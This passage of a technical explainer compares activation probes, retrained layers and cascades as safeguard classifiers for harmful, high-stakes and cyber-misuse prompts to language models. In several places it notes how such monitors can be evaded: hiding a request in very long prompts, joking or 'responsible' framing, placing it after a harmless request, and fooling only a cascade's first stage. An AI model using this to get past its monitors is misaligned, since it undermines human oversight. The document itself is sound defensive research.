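| Harmful token 3 | 0.982 | 0.862 |
| Harmful token 4 | 0.982 | 0.922 |
| Harmful token 5 | 0.982 | 0.952 |
| Next harmless token | 0.018 | 0.485 |

The prompt's score is the maximum, 0.952, and the 995 harmless tokens have no effect on it. The same five tokens in prompts of different lengths give these scores:

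| Prompt length | Mean probe | Moving-average probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 100 tokens | 0.027 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.019 | 0.95 |

The moving average limits the effect of a single stray token. If the prompt's score were instead its highest single-token score, one harmless token with a logit of +4 would give the whole prompt a score of 0.982. With the moving average, the same token produces a peak of only 0.5, below a threshold of, say, 0.8.

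Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because more tokens give a run of harmless ones more chances to score high by accident. Kramár and colleagues later found that this probe flags far too many harmless prompts when they are hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

The researchers fit the probe's weights to activations averaged over whole prompts but apply them to single tokens, whose activations vary much more. To keep the token scores from becoming extreme, they penalize large weights during training 100 times more strongly than they do for the suffix probe.

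### Asking the main model first

The suffix probe handles the problem of long prompts differently. The developer appends an instruction to the user's prompt, runs the main model on it, and applies a linear probe to the activations of the very last token:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h_T + b)$$

Here $T$ is the position of the last token of the instruction. Since each layer draws on the earlier tokens, this token's vector can summarize the whole prompt, and the instruction makes it likely that this summary is about the danger. The study's instruction is to judge whether the dialog contains information that enables biological harm, with warnings that the harm may be hidden behind fiction or code words and that the model should not flag too much. It ends with the words "The dialog was", so the main model has to predict whether "harmful" or "not" comes next. The probe therefore uses activations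 the model computed for a closely related task.

A fixed ending also means the probe always applies to the same kind of token. Without it, the last token might be a question mark in one prompt and a word partway through a sentence in a pre-filled answer in another.

The drawback is that the main model has to process the instruction's extra tokens. Cunningham and colleagues put the overhead at 3%. The instruction has about 90 words, or perhaps 120 tokens, so 3% corresponds to an average prompt of around 4,000 tokens. It would add about 30% to a 400-token prompt.

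### The retrained last layer

A probe can only add up numbers that the main model has already computed. A retrained last layer can compute new ones. The researchers copy the main model's final layer and fine-tune the copy to classify prompts, while all the layers below it stay as they are. With $L$ layers $F_1, \dots, F_L$ and the copy written as $F'_L$, the calculation is

$$a = F_{L-1}(\dots F_2(F_1(x))), \qquad \text{answer from } F_L(a), \qquad \text{verdict from } F'_L(a)$$

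The main model computes $a$ for the prompt anyway, and both branches use it. In a 62-layer model like Gemma 3 27B, the branches would share 61 layers.

The retrained layer also works with the appended instruction. The researchers train it to complete "The dialog was" with "harmful" or "not", so the lower layers have to process the instruction's tokens just for the classifier. These tokens don't change the prompt's activations, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. The main model then writes its answer from the original prompt through its original last layer, so its answers are the same as they would be without the classifier. The developer can retrain the copied layer against a new jailbreak without risking the main model's other abilities.

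Developers had shared a network between a chat model and its guard before. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, did so to fit a guard onto a mobile phone, which has too little memory for a second language model. They keep the chat model's weights frozen and add a small trainable correction to some of its weight matrices. A matrix $W$ becomes

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling constant (unrelated to the one in the moving average) and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices joined along a side of length $r$, here 32. For a $W$ of 4,096 by 4,096, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. With the corrections switched on and a classification output attached, the model works as a guard. With them off, it is the original chat model.

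Elesedy and colleagues report that LoRA-Guard needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer extra parameters than existing guards. This saves memory but not computation. The corrections change the attention step throughout the network, so the activations for guarding differ from those for chatting, and the phone has to run the whole model a second time. Retraining the last layer takes more memory, since one layer of Gemma 3 27B has roughly 400 million parameters and the largest LoRA-Guard (for a chat model with 8 billion) has about 10 million, but only that layer has to run again on the prompt.

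LoRA-Guard also worked much less well on data unlike its training set. On held-out examples from its training dataset, the largest version caught 88% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 15% of harmless ones. On a dataset from OpenAI, it caught 56% and wrongly flagged 51%, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model with 8 billion parameters, caught 79% and wrongly flagged 17%. Elesedy and colleagues think the cause is probably the training data, whose annotators readily labeled things unsafe, rather than the shared network. Developers of later plug-in guards, such as *PGuard* (2026), still train a new guard for each main model.

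### What the overhead figures mean

Anthropic keeps the main model's architecture confidential, so some of the published overheads are made-up but plausible values. These have an asterisk in the table below, which is ordered from weakest to strongest detection.

| Classifier | Overhead (% of main model's computation) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1* | worse than every separate model |
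| Separate model | 0.6 | |
| Separate model | 2 | |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1* | between the 2% and 9% models |
| Suffix probe | 3 | about the same as the moving-average probe |
| Separate model | 9 | |
| Separate model | 25 | |
| One retrained layer | 4.25* | about the same as the 25% model |
| Fully fine-tuned copy of the main model | 100 | slightly better than one retrained layer |

The 0.1% figure for a probe greatly overstates the compute it needs, which favors the separate models in the comparison. A linear probe on one layer of Gemma 3 27B needs 10,752 operations per token, about 0.00002% of what the model itself needs.

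The 4.25% overhead for the retrained layer looks like the sum of 3% for processing the instruction and 1.25% for the layer itself, although Cunningham and colleagues don't break it down. One layer would account for 1.25% of the compute in a model with 80 layers, or 1.6% in one with 62. The exact number doesn't matter much, since even an overhead three times as high would be about half that of the 25% model.

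Prompt length matters more. On the earlier 400-token prompt, the instruction and the extra layer would together add about 31% overhead. The 25% model would also have to process the instruction, raising its overhead to about 32%, so the retrained layer would save almost nothing on short prompts. This is a rough estimate, and a developer could probably shorten the instruction, but a service with mostly short prompts is unlikely to match the 25% model's detection with only 4.25% overhead. The moving-average probe needs no instruction, so its overhead is tiny at any prompt length.

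### What the probes and the retrained layer detect

The two probes that cope with long prompts do about equally well, which makes the suffix probe hard to recommend. It has at least 30 times the overhead of the moving-average probe, and the extra tokens can delay the answer. (Other researchers have since tested appended instructions on data unlike the probe's training data, where the comparison may come out differently.)

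The mean probe has the same weights as the moving-average probe but does worse than the 0.6% model. The rule for pooling token scores therefore matters more here than the choice between a 0.6% and a 2% separate model. Testing only the mean probe would have made probes look uncompetitive.

The suffix probe and the retrained layer both use the same instruction and give their verdict at its last token. The probe can only weigh the activations at that token, while the retrained layer can also relearn how to collect and combine information from the rest of the prompt. This raises detection from between the levels of the 2% and 9% models to about the level of the 25% model, and adds roughly one percentage point of overhead.

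Retraining more layers doesn't seem to help. Cunningham and colleagues also retrained the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and found no clear trend. All the versions performed slightly worse than the fully fine-tuned copy, and any improvement from adding layers was smaller than the variation between training runs. With only three runs of each version, the researchers could have missed a small benefit, but there is little reason to spend compute on retraining a second layer. The lower layers apparently compute most of what the classifier needs already, which fits the researchers' earlier finding that linear probes work well on activations right up to the last layer.

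The retrained layer did as well on the test set as some fully trained models, even though its loss (a measure of prediction error) was much higher on data like the training data. Much smaller models with a similar loss did far worse on the test set. The researchers think the retrained layer generalizes better to unfamiliar prompts because it sits on top of a larger network. A large model may, for instance, be able to decode a cipher that a small one can't. If the researchers are right, a developer who compares classifiers only on data like the training data will underrate those that reuse the main model.

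The retrained layer's advantage may come from the main model's training as well as its size. The small classifiers started from base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained as assistants. The retrained layer used a version of the main model already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that model's activations may well separate dangerous requests from harmless ones more clearly for that reason. A main model in production always has this training, so the advantage would carry over to deployment. But a developer could also start a small classifier from a small assistant model, and the study doesn't compare the retrained layer with one of those.

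### Probes as the first stage of a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues then tested each of the classifiers that use less compute as the first stage of a cascade, with the fully fine-tuned copy of the main model as the second. With the moving-average probe or the retrained layer first, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, without a significant loss of detection. Both the probes and the retrained layer made better first stages than the small separate models at every level of compute.

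The retrained layer was generally the best first stage, but for a total overhead below 5% the moving-average probe was better. The cost formula explains why. The second stage costs as much as the main model, so each percentage point of traffic escalated adds one percentage point of overhead. The first stage's own overhead determines how much remains for escalation:

| First stage | Escalation rate at 5% total overhead | Escalation rate at 10% total overhead |
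|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| 0.6% model | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| 2% model | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Suffix probe | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| One retrained layer | 0.75% | 5.75% |
| 9% model | – | 1.0% |

At 5%, the retrained layer uses nearly the whole compute budget before the second stage runs. It can therefore escalate fewer than one harmless prompt in a hundred, while the probe can escalate almost one in twenty. At 10%, the retrained layer can escalate enough prompts to benefit from its better detection. On ordinary traffic, both methods would probably use less compute than this, since harmless prompts that look dangerous are much rarer there than in the test set.

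Some of the cascades did slightly better than their second stage alone. This is surprising because the first stage is weaker and the system doesn't average the two scores. The first stage can only prevent the second from flagging a prompt. The researchers attribute the improvement to the two classifiers making different mistakes.

For example, suppose the second stage alone catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A lenient first stage escalates 99.5% of harmful prompts and 30% of harmless ones. If the two stages' errors are unrelated, the first stage removes 70% of the second stage's false positives and 0.5% of its correct flags, so the cascade catches 89.6% of harmful prompts with a false positive rate of 0.3%. The developer can then lower the second stage's threshold until the cascade's false positive rate is back at 1%. If the second stage catches 94% of harmful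 prompts at this lower threshold, the cascade catches 93.5%, compared with 90% for the second stage alone at the same false positive rate.

If the two stages made the same mistakes, the first would escalate the harmless prompts that the second wrongly flags, and the improvement would disappear. It also disappears when the first stage escalates too few prompts. If the first stage escalates only half of the harmful prompts, the cascade can catch at most half, however many false positives the developer accepts, and it can do worse than the first stage would on its own.

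Cunningham and colleagues suggest two improvements to this design. The system could include the first stage's score in the final verdict, or the first stage could decide both clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases, as in the cascade of Kramár and colleagues.

### Better small models and attackers who adapt

The small separate models in the study could have been better. Their training text was proportional to their size, so the 2% model had about 2% as much as the main model. A developer who wants a classifier for heavy use would train a small model for much longer, because training is a one-time cost and running the model is an ongoing one. Distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs, could also improve it. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that either change might make small models the better choice.

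This is a bigger problem for the retrained layer than for the moving-average probe. A longer-trained model with an overhead of 4% might match the retrained layer, and it would have the practical advantages of a separate classifier. But more training won't make a separate language model need as little compute as the probe's weighted sum. A better model with an overhead of 2% could beat the probe on detection, but its overhead would still be at least 20 times as high.

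The more serious limitation is that nobody attacked these classifiers. The red-teamers who wrote the 2,500 test prompts were attacking Claude 3.5 models and knew nothing about the probes, which run on a Claude 3 model. The results therefore show how well the classifiers detect attacks that weren't designed to evade them. An attacker who can send prompts and see which ones get through would look for the classifier's own weaknesses, and a good score on old attacks is weak evidence that it has few.

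Probes may be worse than separate models under direct attack. One reason the researchers mention is that a probe is part of the model under attack. Wording that stops the main model from refusing by changing how it represents a request may also lower the probe's score. With a separate classifier, the attacker has to fool two differently trained networks. But the main model must represent the request well enough to answer it usefully, which may limit how thoroughly an attacker can hide it from a probe. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

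The researchers also warn that a cascade whose first stage is even slightly weaker on ordinary data could give a significant advantage to an attacker, who may have to fool only that stage. For the same reason, they doubt that the cascades that beat their own second stage on the test set would still do so against an attacker trying to get past the first stage. They recommend adaptive red-teaming before any deployment.

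## Detecting high-stakes conversations on an open-weight model

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's experiment because the weights of its Claude models are private. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports a similar comparison on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, and its code and data are public.

The target is also different. It is high-stakes interactions, defined here as those whose context indicates that the model's output or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. Examples include a patient asking for medical advice and someone asking how to invest their savings, neither of whom is doing anything wrong. A developer would usually want to check the answers in such conversations more carefully rather than have the model refuse to answer.

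### Synthetic training data and six outside test sets

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training data. It first invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, about the same topic and the same kinds of people. In the high-stakes half of one pair, a teacher and her students find dead fish near a chemical plant that discharges untreated waste. In the low-stakes half, another class loses interest in its composting project. GPT-4o then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send, in four languages and a range of tones and lengths. About 8,000 messages remained after filtering.

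The researchers filtered out messages whose stakes GPT-4o rated as middling or with low confidence, and messages that depended too much on telltale words such as "trivial". A classifier that only counts words labels 88.9% of the training data correctly, so a probe could do well on that data by learning vocabulary alone. On the test sets, however, a word-based classifier did far worse than the probes, so the probes must have learned more than vocabulary.

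The test sets come from existing collections and look quite different from the training messages, which average about 100 tokens.

| Test set | Contents | Items | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chats with harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| Aya Redteaming | Multilingual prompts meant to elicit harmful answers | 1,513 | 23 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools | 734 | 804 |
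| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |

GPT-4o labeled these too, and the researchers again dropped the ambiguous cases and balanced each set to be half high-stakes. When they labeled a small sample by hand, their labels matched GPT-4o's on 86.7% of items and each other's on only 77.6%. GPT-4o's labels therefore seem reasonable, but a probe could still do well partly by learning quirks in GPT-4o's labeling. Dropping the ambiguous cases also makes the test easier than real traffic.

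### Three ways to weight the tokens

All the probes use activations from layer 31 of Llama's 80 layers, but they differ in how they pool the tokens. The logit of token $t$ is $z_t = w \cdot h_t$. McKenzie and colleagues tried using the mean logit, the maximum and the last token's logit, as well as three less obvious rules.

The max-of-rolling-means probe averages the logits in every window of 40 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

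$$s = \max_i \frac{1}{40}\sum_{t=i}^{i+39} z_t$$

Like Anthropic's moving-average probe, this probe responds to a dangerous passage but not to a single stray word. But it has a much longer window, so the passage has to be longer to trigger it.

The softmax probe uses every token but gives more weight to those with higher logits:

$$s = \sum_t \frac{e^{z_t/\phi}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\phi}}\, z_t$$

The temperature $\phi$ controls how uneven the weights are. At a very high temperature, all tokens count equally and the probe computes the mean, while at a temperature near zero only the highest logit counts. The researchers used $\phi = 5$.

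Take the earlier example of a 1,000-token prompt in which five consecutive tokens have a logit of +4 and all the others have −4:

| Pooling rule | Logit of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Mean | −3.96 |
| Softmax, $\phi = 5$ | −3.81 |
| Max of rolling means, 40 tokens | −3.00 |
| Softmax, $\phi = 1$ | +3.50 |
| Maximum | +4.00 |

With these logits, a softmax probe at temperature $\phi = 5$ is nearly a mean probe. Training can change this, because multiplying $w$ by five has the same effect on the token weights as dividing $\phi$ by five.

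The attention probe separates how important a token is from how high-stakes it is. It learns two vectors and computes two numbers for each token, $q_t = w_q \cdot h_t$ for importance and $v_t = w_v \cdot h_t$ for stakes:

$$s = \sum_t \frac{e^{q_t}}{\sum_u e^{q_u}}\, v_t$$

This lets a calm word outweigh an alarming one, which a softmax probe can't do because its weights rise with the logits. In an invented example, "jammer" has a stakes value of +4 and an importance of 0, while "research" has a stakes value of −2 and an importance of 2. Their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so together they score about −1.3, whereas a plain average would give +1. This extra flexibility can also cause mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues show a real prompt about a jammer that the probe classified as low-stakes because the words "research" and "purposes" had most of the weight.

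Kramár and colleagues later adapted attention and rolling-means probes for Gemini, and Anthropic built softmax weighting into the training loss of a production probe.

The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with only small differences between them. The mean probe's result is surprising because it did worse than every separate model in Anthropic's experiment. McKenzie and colleagues think the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its text, which favors rules that use every token, whereas a disguised weapons request may be only a few words in a long prompt. The best pooling rule therefore depends on what the developer wants to detect.

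### Probes against prompted and fine-tuned models

McKenzie and colleagues compared the probes with two kinds of separate classifier. They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on the same synthetic messages. They also prompted six models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to classify each conversation without fine-tuning them. For the prompted models, they compared the probabilities of a "high-stakes" and a "low-stakes" reply instead of generating a written verdict, which avoids refusals and gives a continuous score. They tried four prompts on development data and chose one for each model, so the prompted models are fairly strong baselines.

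The table gives the overhead of the prompted models as a share of Llama 3.3 70B's own computation, calculated from the researchers' cost formulas.

| Monitor | Overhead | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.00002% | 0.916 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.5% | 0.713 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4% | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 0.877 or 0.916 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17% | 0.908 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 0.945 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.929 or 0.970 |

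McKenzie and colleagues report two different values for two of the Llama models, without explaining why. The values for the other prompted models come from the same list as the higher pair, so they may also be somewhat too high. With either set of values, the probe is about as good as a prompted model with 8 to 12 billion parameters and worse than one with 70 billion. It beat the fine-tuned 1B models and the fine-tuned Gemma 12B, but not the fine-tuned Llama 8B. The researchers suspect they tuned Gemma's training poorly, since the larger model should not have done worse.

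A softmax probe takes 16,384 operations per token and Llama 3.1 8B takes about 16 billion, a ratio of nearly a million. This is where the paper gets its "six orders of magnitude". The paper lists the same 16,384 operations for the attention probe, but that probe computes two weighted sums, so by the same counting it takes twice as many. The ratio for the attention probe is then closer to 500,000, though the correction makes no practical difference.

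Most of the best monitor's 100% overhead may be avoidable. Llama 3.3 70B is both the main model and the monitor, so a developer could append the question about stakes to the conversation and reuse the activations already computed. The model would then need to process only the question's tokens, as with Anthropic's suffix probe. McKenzie and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test whether the changed prompt would reduce accuracy. If it doesn't, much of the difference in compute between the probe and the best monitor would disappear.

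Asking the prompted models to reason in writing before giving a verdict raised Gemma 12B's score from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered Llama 70B's from 0.970 to 0.928. When asked to reason first, the 1B Llama failed to produce a valid verdict 77% of the time.

In a summary of the work, McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 labeled examples from the test distribution raised the probes' mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the separate models. This is a good reason to collect some real examples before deploying a probe. It is weaker evidence that probes are better than language models, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the separate models on the same examples.

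### The gap at strict thresholds

At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detected about 43% of high-stakes conversations, while prompted Llama 70B detected about 55%. David and Fomin (2026) cite these figures in *Prompted to Discriminate* and treat 1% as the false positive rate at which a deployed guardrail would operate.

A gap like this has little effect on AUROC. Even a 12-point gap at every false positive rate from 0 to 1% changes it by only $0.12 \times 0.01 = 0.0012$. McKenzie and colleagues describe the probes as better than prompted Llama 8B on mean AUROC, yet the 8B model detected more high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate.

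The exact size of the gap is uncertain because some test sets are too small for such a strict threshold. MTS Dialog has 43 low-stakes items, so one false positive already gives a rate of 2.3%. The threshold allows two or three false positives on Mental Health and MT Samples.

Some of the weakness may come from the training data rather than the probes. On the Anthropic test set, at low false positive rates, the fine-tuned language models did about as poorly as the probes, and both had been trained on the synthetic messages. The prompted model, which had not been trained on them, did much better.

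The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the separate models could work alone in a system where false positives affect users directly. They suggest using a probe as a first stage at a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, because it detects far more at that rate. This would add at least 2% to 5% to the main model's computation with Llama 8B as the second stage, and at least 20% to 40% with Llama 70B. The actual increase would be larger, because the second stage would also have to process the high-stakes conversations themselves, which are much more common than weapons requests.

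### Sending the uncertain cases to a language model

For their cascade, McKenzie and colleagues ranked all conversations by probe score and had a language model also score the $k$% closest to the median. With $k = 20$, these are the conversations between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Their final score is the average of the probe's and the language model's scores, and every other conversation keeps its probe score. They varied $k$ from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. At $k = 100$, both classifiers score every conversation, so the cascade is an ensemble.

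When the language model was better than the probe, the cascade typically gave a higher AUROC than the language model alone with the same compute, or the same AUROC with a third to a half of the compute. For example, sending 40% of the conversations to the fine-tuned Llama 8B and leaving the rest to the probe worked as well as running the Llama 8B on all of them, and reduced the overhead from about 11% to 4.6%.

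With larger compute budgets, some combinations did better than either part alone. Averaging the probe with the fine-tuned Gemma 1B improved the result even though Gemma is worse than the probe, so the two must make partly different mistakes. Averaging it with the prompted Gemma 1B made the result much worse. No combination beat running prompted Llama 70B on every conversation, but a cascade came close with a fraction of the compute.

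Choosing cases around the median works here because exactly half of each test set is high-stakes, which puts the median near the boundary between the classes. Real traffic isn't split so evenly. If 50 of 1,000 conversations are high-stakes, a decent probe ranks most of them in the top 100 or so. A cascade with $k = 20$ would send the conversations ranked 401st to 600th to the language model, nearly all of them plainly low-stakes, and leave the difficult ones to the probe. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend this selection rule for deployment. A developer could instead escalate conversations that score near the point where the probe is least reliable, but the savings might then differ from those in the experiment.

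### Ordinary users, not attackers

People in high-stakes conversations mostly have no reason to hide that the stakes are high, so these results apply to monitoring ordinary use. Two of the test sets contain attempts to get harmful answers, but the people who wrote those prompts were not trying to evade a probe.

The researchers wrote about 100 difficult prompts and found several weaknesses. The attention probe flagged a harmless question about leaving by an emergency exit because it contained the word "emergency". Jokes and ethical language, as in "responsible money laundering", lowered the scores of serious requests. Placing a request for ways to harass people after a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary also lowered its score. An attacker could use any of them. The researchers did not measure how often these tricks would work, or whether they would work less often on a separate model.

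### Polynomial probes

A linear probe can only add up evidence. A text with a lot about poisons and nothing about hurting anyone may therefore score as high as one with some of each. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add terms that multiply activations together, because a product is large only when both of its factors are. Write $h$ for the average activation vector of a prompt, with $d$ numbers in it. Their probe of degree $n$ is

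$$P_n(h) = b + w \cdot h + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot h)^k$$

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. For each further degree $k$, the probe computes $R = 64$ new weighted sums of the activations, raises them to the power $k$ and adds them with weights $\lambda_{k,r}$. These powers contain products of activations, so two activations $x$ and $y$ can be multiplied using $\frac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \frac{1}{4}(x-y)^2 = xy$. For Gemma 3 27B, 64 weighted sums take about 344,000 weights, while a separate weight for every pair of activations would take $5376^2$, or about 29 million.

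Oldfield and colleagues train the probe one degree at a time and freeze the lower degrees before adding the next. The formula therefore still works as a classifier when cut off at any degree, and at degree 1 it is the original linear probe. To classify a prompt, the system computes the linear score first and stops if $\sigma(s)$ is close enough to 0 or 1. Otherwise it adds the second-degree term and checks again, continuing up to degree 5 if needed. With a stopping margin of 0.1, the system stops after the linear score if $\sigma(s)$ is 0.97 but continues if it is 0.6.

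They tested this on WildGuardMix, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. They measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of harmful prompts caught.

| Main model | Linear probe | Degree-5 probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 |
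| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The gains are small on average, though accuracy rose by almost 10 points for some categories of harm, such as requests for private information about individuals. The choice of layer matters about as much as the polynomial's extra degrees. On Gemma, the linear probe scores 88.03 at layer 32 and 86.86 at layer 40, a larger difference than the one between the linear and polynomial probes at layer 32.

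A cascade through the degrees performed about as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. This saving matters little because the full degree-5 probe is already small. It has 1.38 million parameters and needs about 2.8 million operations per prompt, while Gemma 3 27B needs more than 50 billion per token. A developer who wants the polynomial's better detection could compute all five degrees every time.

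Oldfield and colleagues also compared their probes on Gemma with separate models. The degree-5 probe scored 88.5 and the linear probe 86.9, ahead of GPT-4o mini at 86.6, Claude 3 Haiku at 83.2 and Llama Guard 3 8B at 76.9. They call the comparison preliminary because they trained the probes on WildGuardMix, with its particular definition of harmful content, but did not fine-tune the separate models on it. GPT-4o mini came within 0.3 points of the linear probe without that fine-tuning, and a separate model fine-tuned on the same data might well have beaten both probes.

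## Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse of Gemini

Most of the texts in the two comparisons above are at most a few thousand tokens long. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold several software projects, and a probe that works well on a paragraph can fail almost completely at that length. Kramár and colleagues encountered this problem while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, in a study published in January 2026 and revised in February.

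The main model is Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes use activations from a single layer halfway through the network and score only the prompt. The separate classifiers are Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro, from smallest to largest. The researchers didn't fine-tune these models but gave all three the same instructions for spotting cyber misuse. They also tried eight other sets of instructions, but none reduced both false positives and missed attacks.

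The probes were trained on 3,175 labeled prompts, while the language models were given only instructions. In Anthropic's first classifier study, small fine-tuned models did better than a larger prompted one, so a fine-tuned Gemini might well beat the prompted models tested here.

### Attackers, defenders and programmers

A request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code can be worded identically whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them. Students ask how famous attacks worked, and security teams ask how to attack their own systems. Harmful cyber requests also resemble ordinary programming requests, which are far more common than questions about nerve agents. A classifier that reacts to technical vocabulary would flag a large share of legitimate traffic.

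The researchers built nine test sets to cover these cases, all of them different in some way from the training data.

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Coding requests from users |
| Ordinary long prompts | Coding requests with whole code repositories attached, over 900,000 tokens on average |
| Security questions | Harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked |
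| Security conversations | Synthetic conversations about security that never become malicious |
| Short attacks | Harmful requests of under 10,000 tokens, collected by security experts |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests placed before, after or between code repositories |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that start harmless or ambiguous and escalate |
| Existing jailbreaks | Short attacks with publicly known jailbreak techniques applied |
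| Red-team prompts | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories |

The training data had no long prompts or jailbreaks and only 41 multi-turn attacks.

### How a long prompt hides an attack

The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks because a short request has almost no effect on an average over 900,000 tokens. The same dilution problem occurred in Anthropic's experiment on a much smaller scale.

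An attention probe should cope better, because it learns which tokens are important, but the plain attention probe still missed 87.88%. The weights it gives to the tokens of a prompt add up to 1, so every additional harmless token takes a little weight away from the harmful ones. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens whose importance is 5 higher than that of all the others. Since weights grow exponentially with importance, each of them has $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of a harmless token. With a value of +4 for harmful tokens and −4 for harmless ones, the prompt's score depends on its length as follows:

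| Harmless tokens | Weight on the harmful passage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% | +3.05 |
| 10,000 | 43% | −0.59 |
| 100,000 | 7% | −3.45 |
| 900,000 | 0.8% | −3.93 |

A difference of 5 is enough on short prompts, so a probe trained only on those is unlikely to learn a larger one. With 900,000 harmless tokens, the difference would have to be about 9.8 to give the passage even half the weight.

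In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, as expected from dilution. At one point they call this problem "overtriggering", which would mean the opposite, that the probe flags too many harmless prompts.

### MultiMax

The researchers' first remedy, called MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum. A small neural network $\phi$ first converts each token's activations $h_t$ into a shorter vector, $y_t = \phi(h_t)$. The probe then has $H$ scoring vectors $v_1, \dots, v_H$, called heads, which can each learn to respond to a different sign of an attack. Each head takes its highest score anywhere in the prompt, and the probe adds up the results:

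$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_t \,(v_k \cdot y_t)$$

Harmless tokens can't lower a maximum. In the example above, a head that gives harmful tokens +4 would score the prompt at +4, no matter how long the prompt was.

The neural network makes this probe larger than a linear one, but it is still far smaller than a language model. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) describes a ten-head version with about 412,000 parameters for Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. The probe needs roughly 0.8 million operations per token, or 0.005% of the model's 18 billion.

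Zhang and colleagues also tested how well MultiMax finds a short passage in a longer text. They inserted personal information into half of a set of documents, each cut to 2,048 tokens, and trained probes to detect it. MultiMax classified all 100 test documents correctly, while a neural network applied to one averaged vector got 72% right. But the documents were far too short to show the false positives that come with taking a maximum over a very long prompt.

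Suppose a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold by accident. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, while a prompt of 900,000 has a $1 - e^{-0.9}$, or 59%, chance. In the Gemini study, a probe trained and run with MultiMax flagged 7.76% of the harmless long prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82.14%, perhaps because each extra head adds another maximum that a harmless token can raise by accident.

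### A maximum over short windows

For most of their later experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that combines the attention and rolling-means probes from the high-stakes study. It computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest one. For one head, with $q_j$ for the importance of token $j$ and $r_j = v \cdot y_j$ for its value,

$$\bar{r}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q_j}\, r_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q_j}}, \qquad s = \max_t \bar{r}_t$$

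The default version has ten heads. Both sums cover only ten tokens, so text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage. A stray token has less influence than under MultiMax, because the average also includes its neighbors. If one token has a value of +4, the other nine have −4 and all ten are weighted equally, the window's average is −3.2.

This protection depends on the importances that the probe learns. If the stray token's importance is 5 higher than its neighbors', it has 94% of the weight in its window and raises the average to +3.5. The results suggest that the averaging helps anyway:

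| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean linear | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Plain attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Plain attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Of the probes in this table trained only on short prompts, only the rolling-window attention probe has low rates in both columns.

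The rolling window seems to matter only when prompts are much longer in deployment than in training. On public classification tasks without this difference in length, the plain attention probe on Gemma 2 9B had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared to 0.979 for the rolling-window version.

Any rule that takes a maximum can still let a few words decide the verdict. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that this causes false positives on harmless expert discussions, which use the same terms as dangerous requests. Instead of the single best window, they average the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows, so one brief spike counts for less. They also penalize uneven scores on harmless examples in training. With both changes, they report better detection of biological-weapons requests at a 1% false positive rate than with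 several earlier designs, including the rolling-window attention probe. (Neighboring windows overlap almost completely, so eight of them can still lie within one sentence.)

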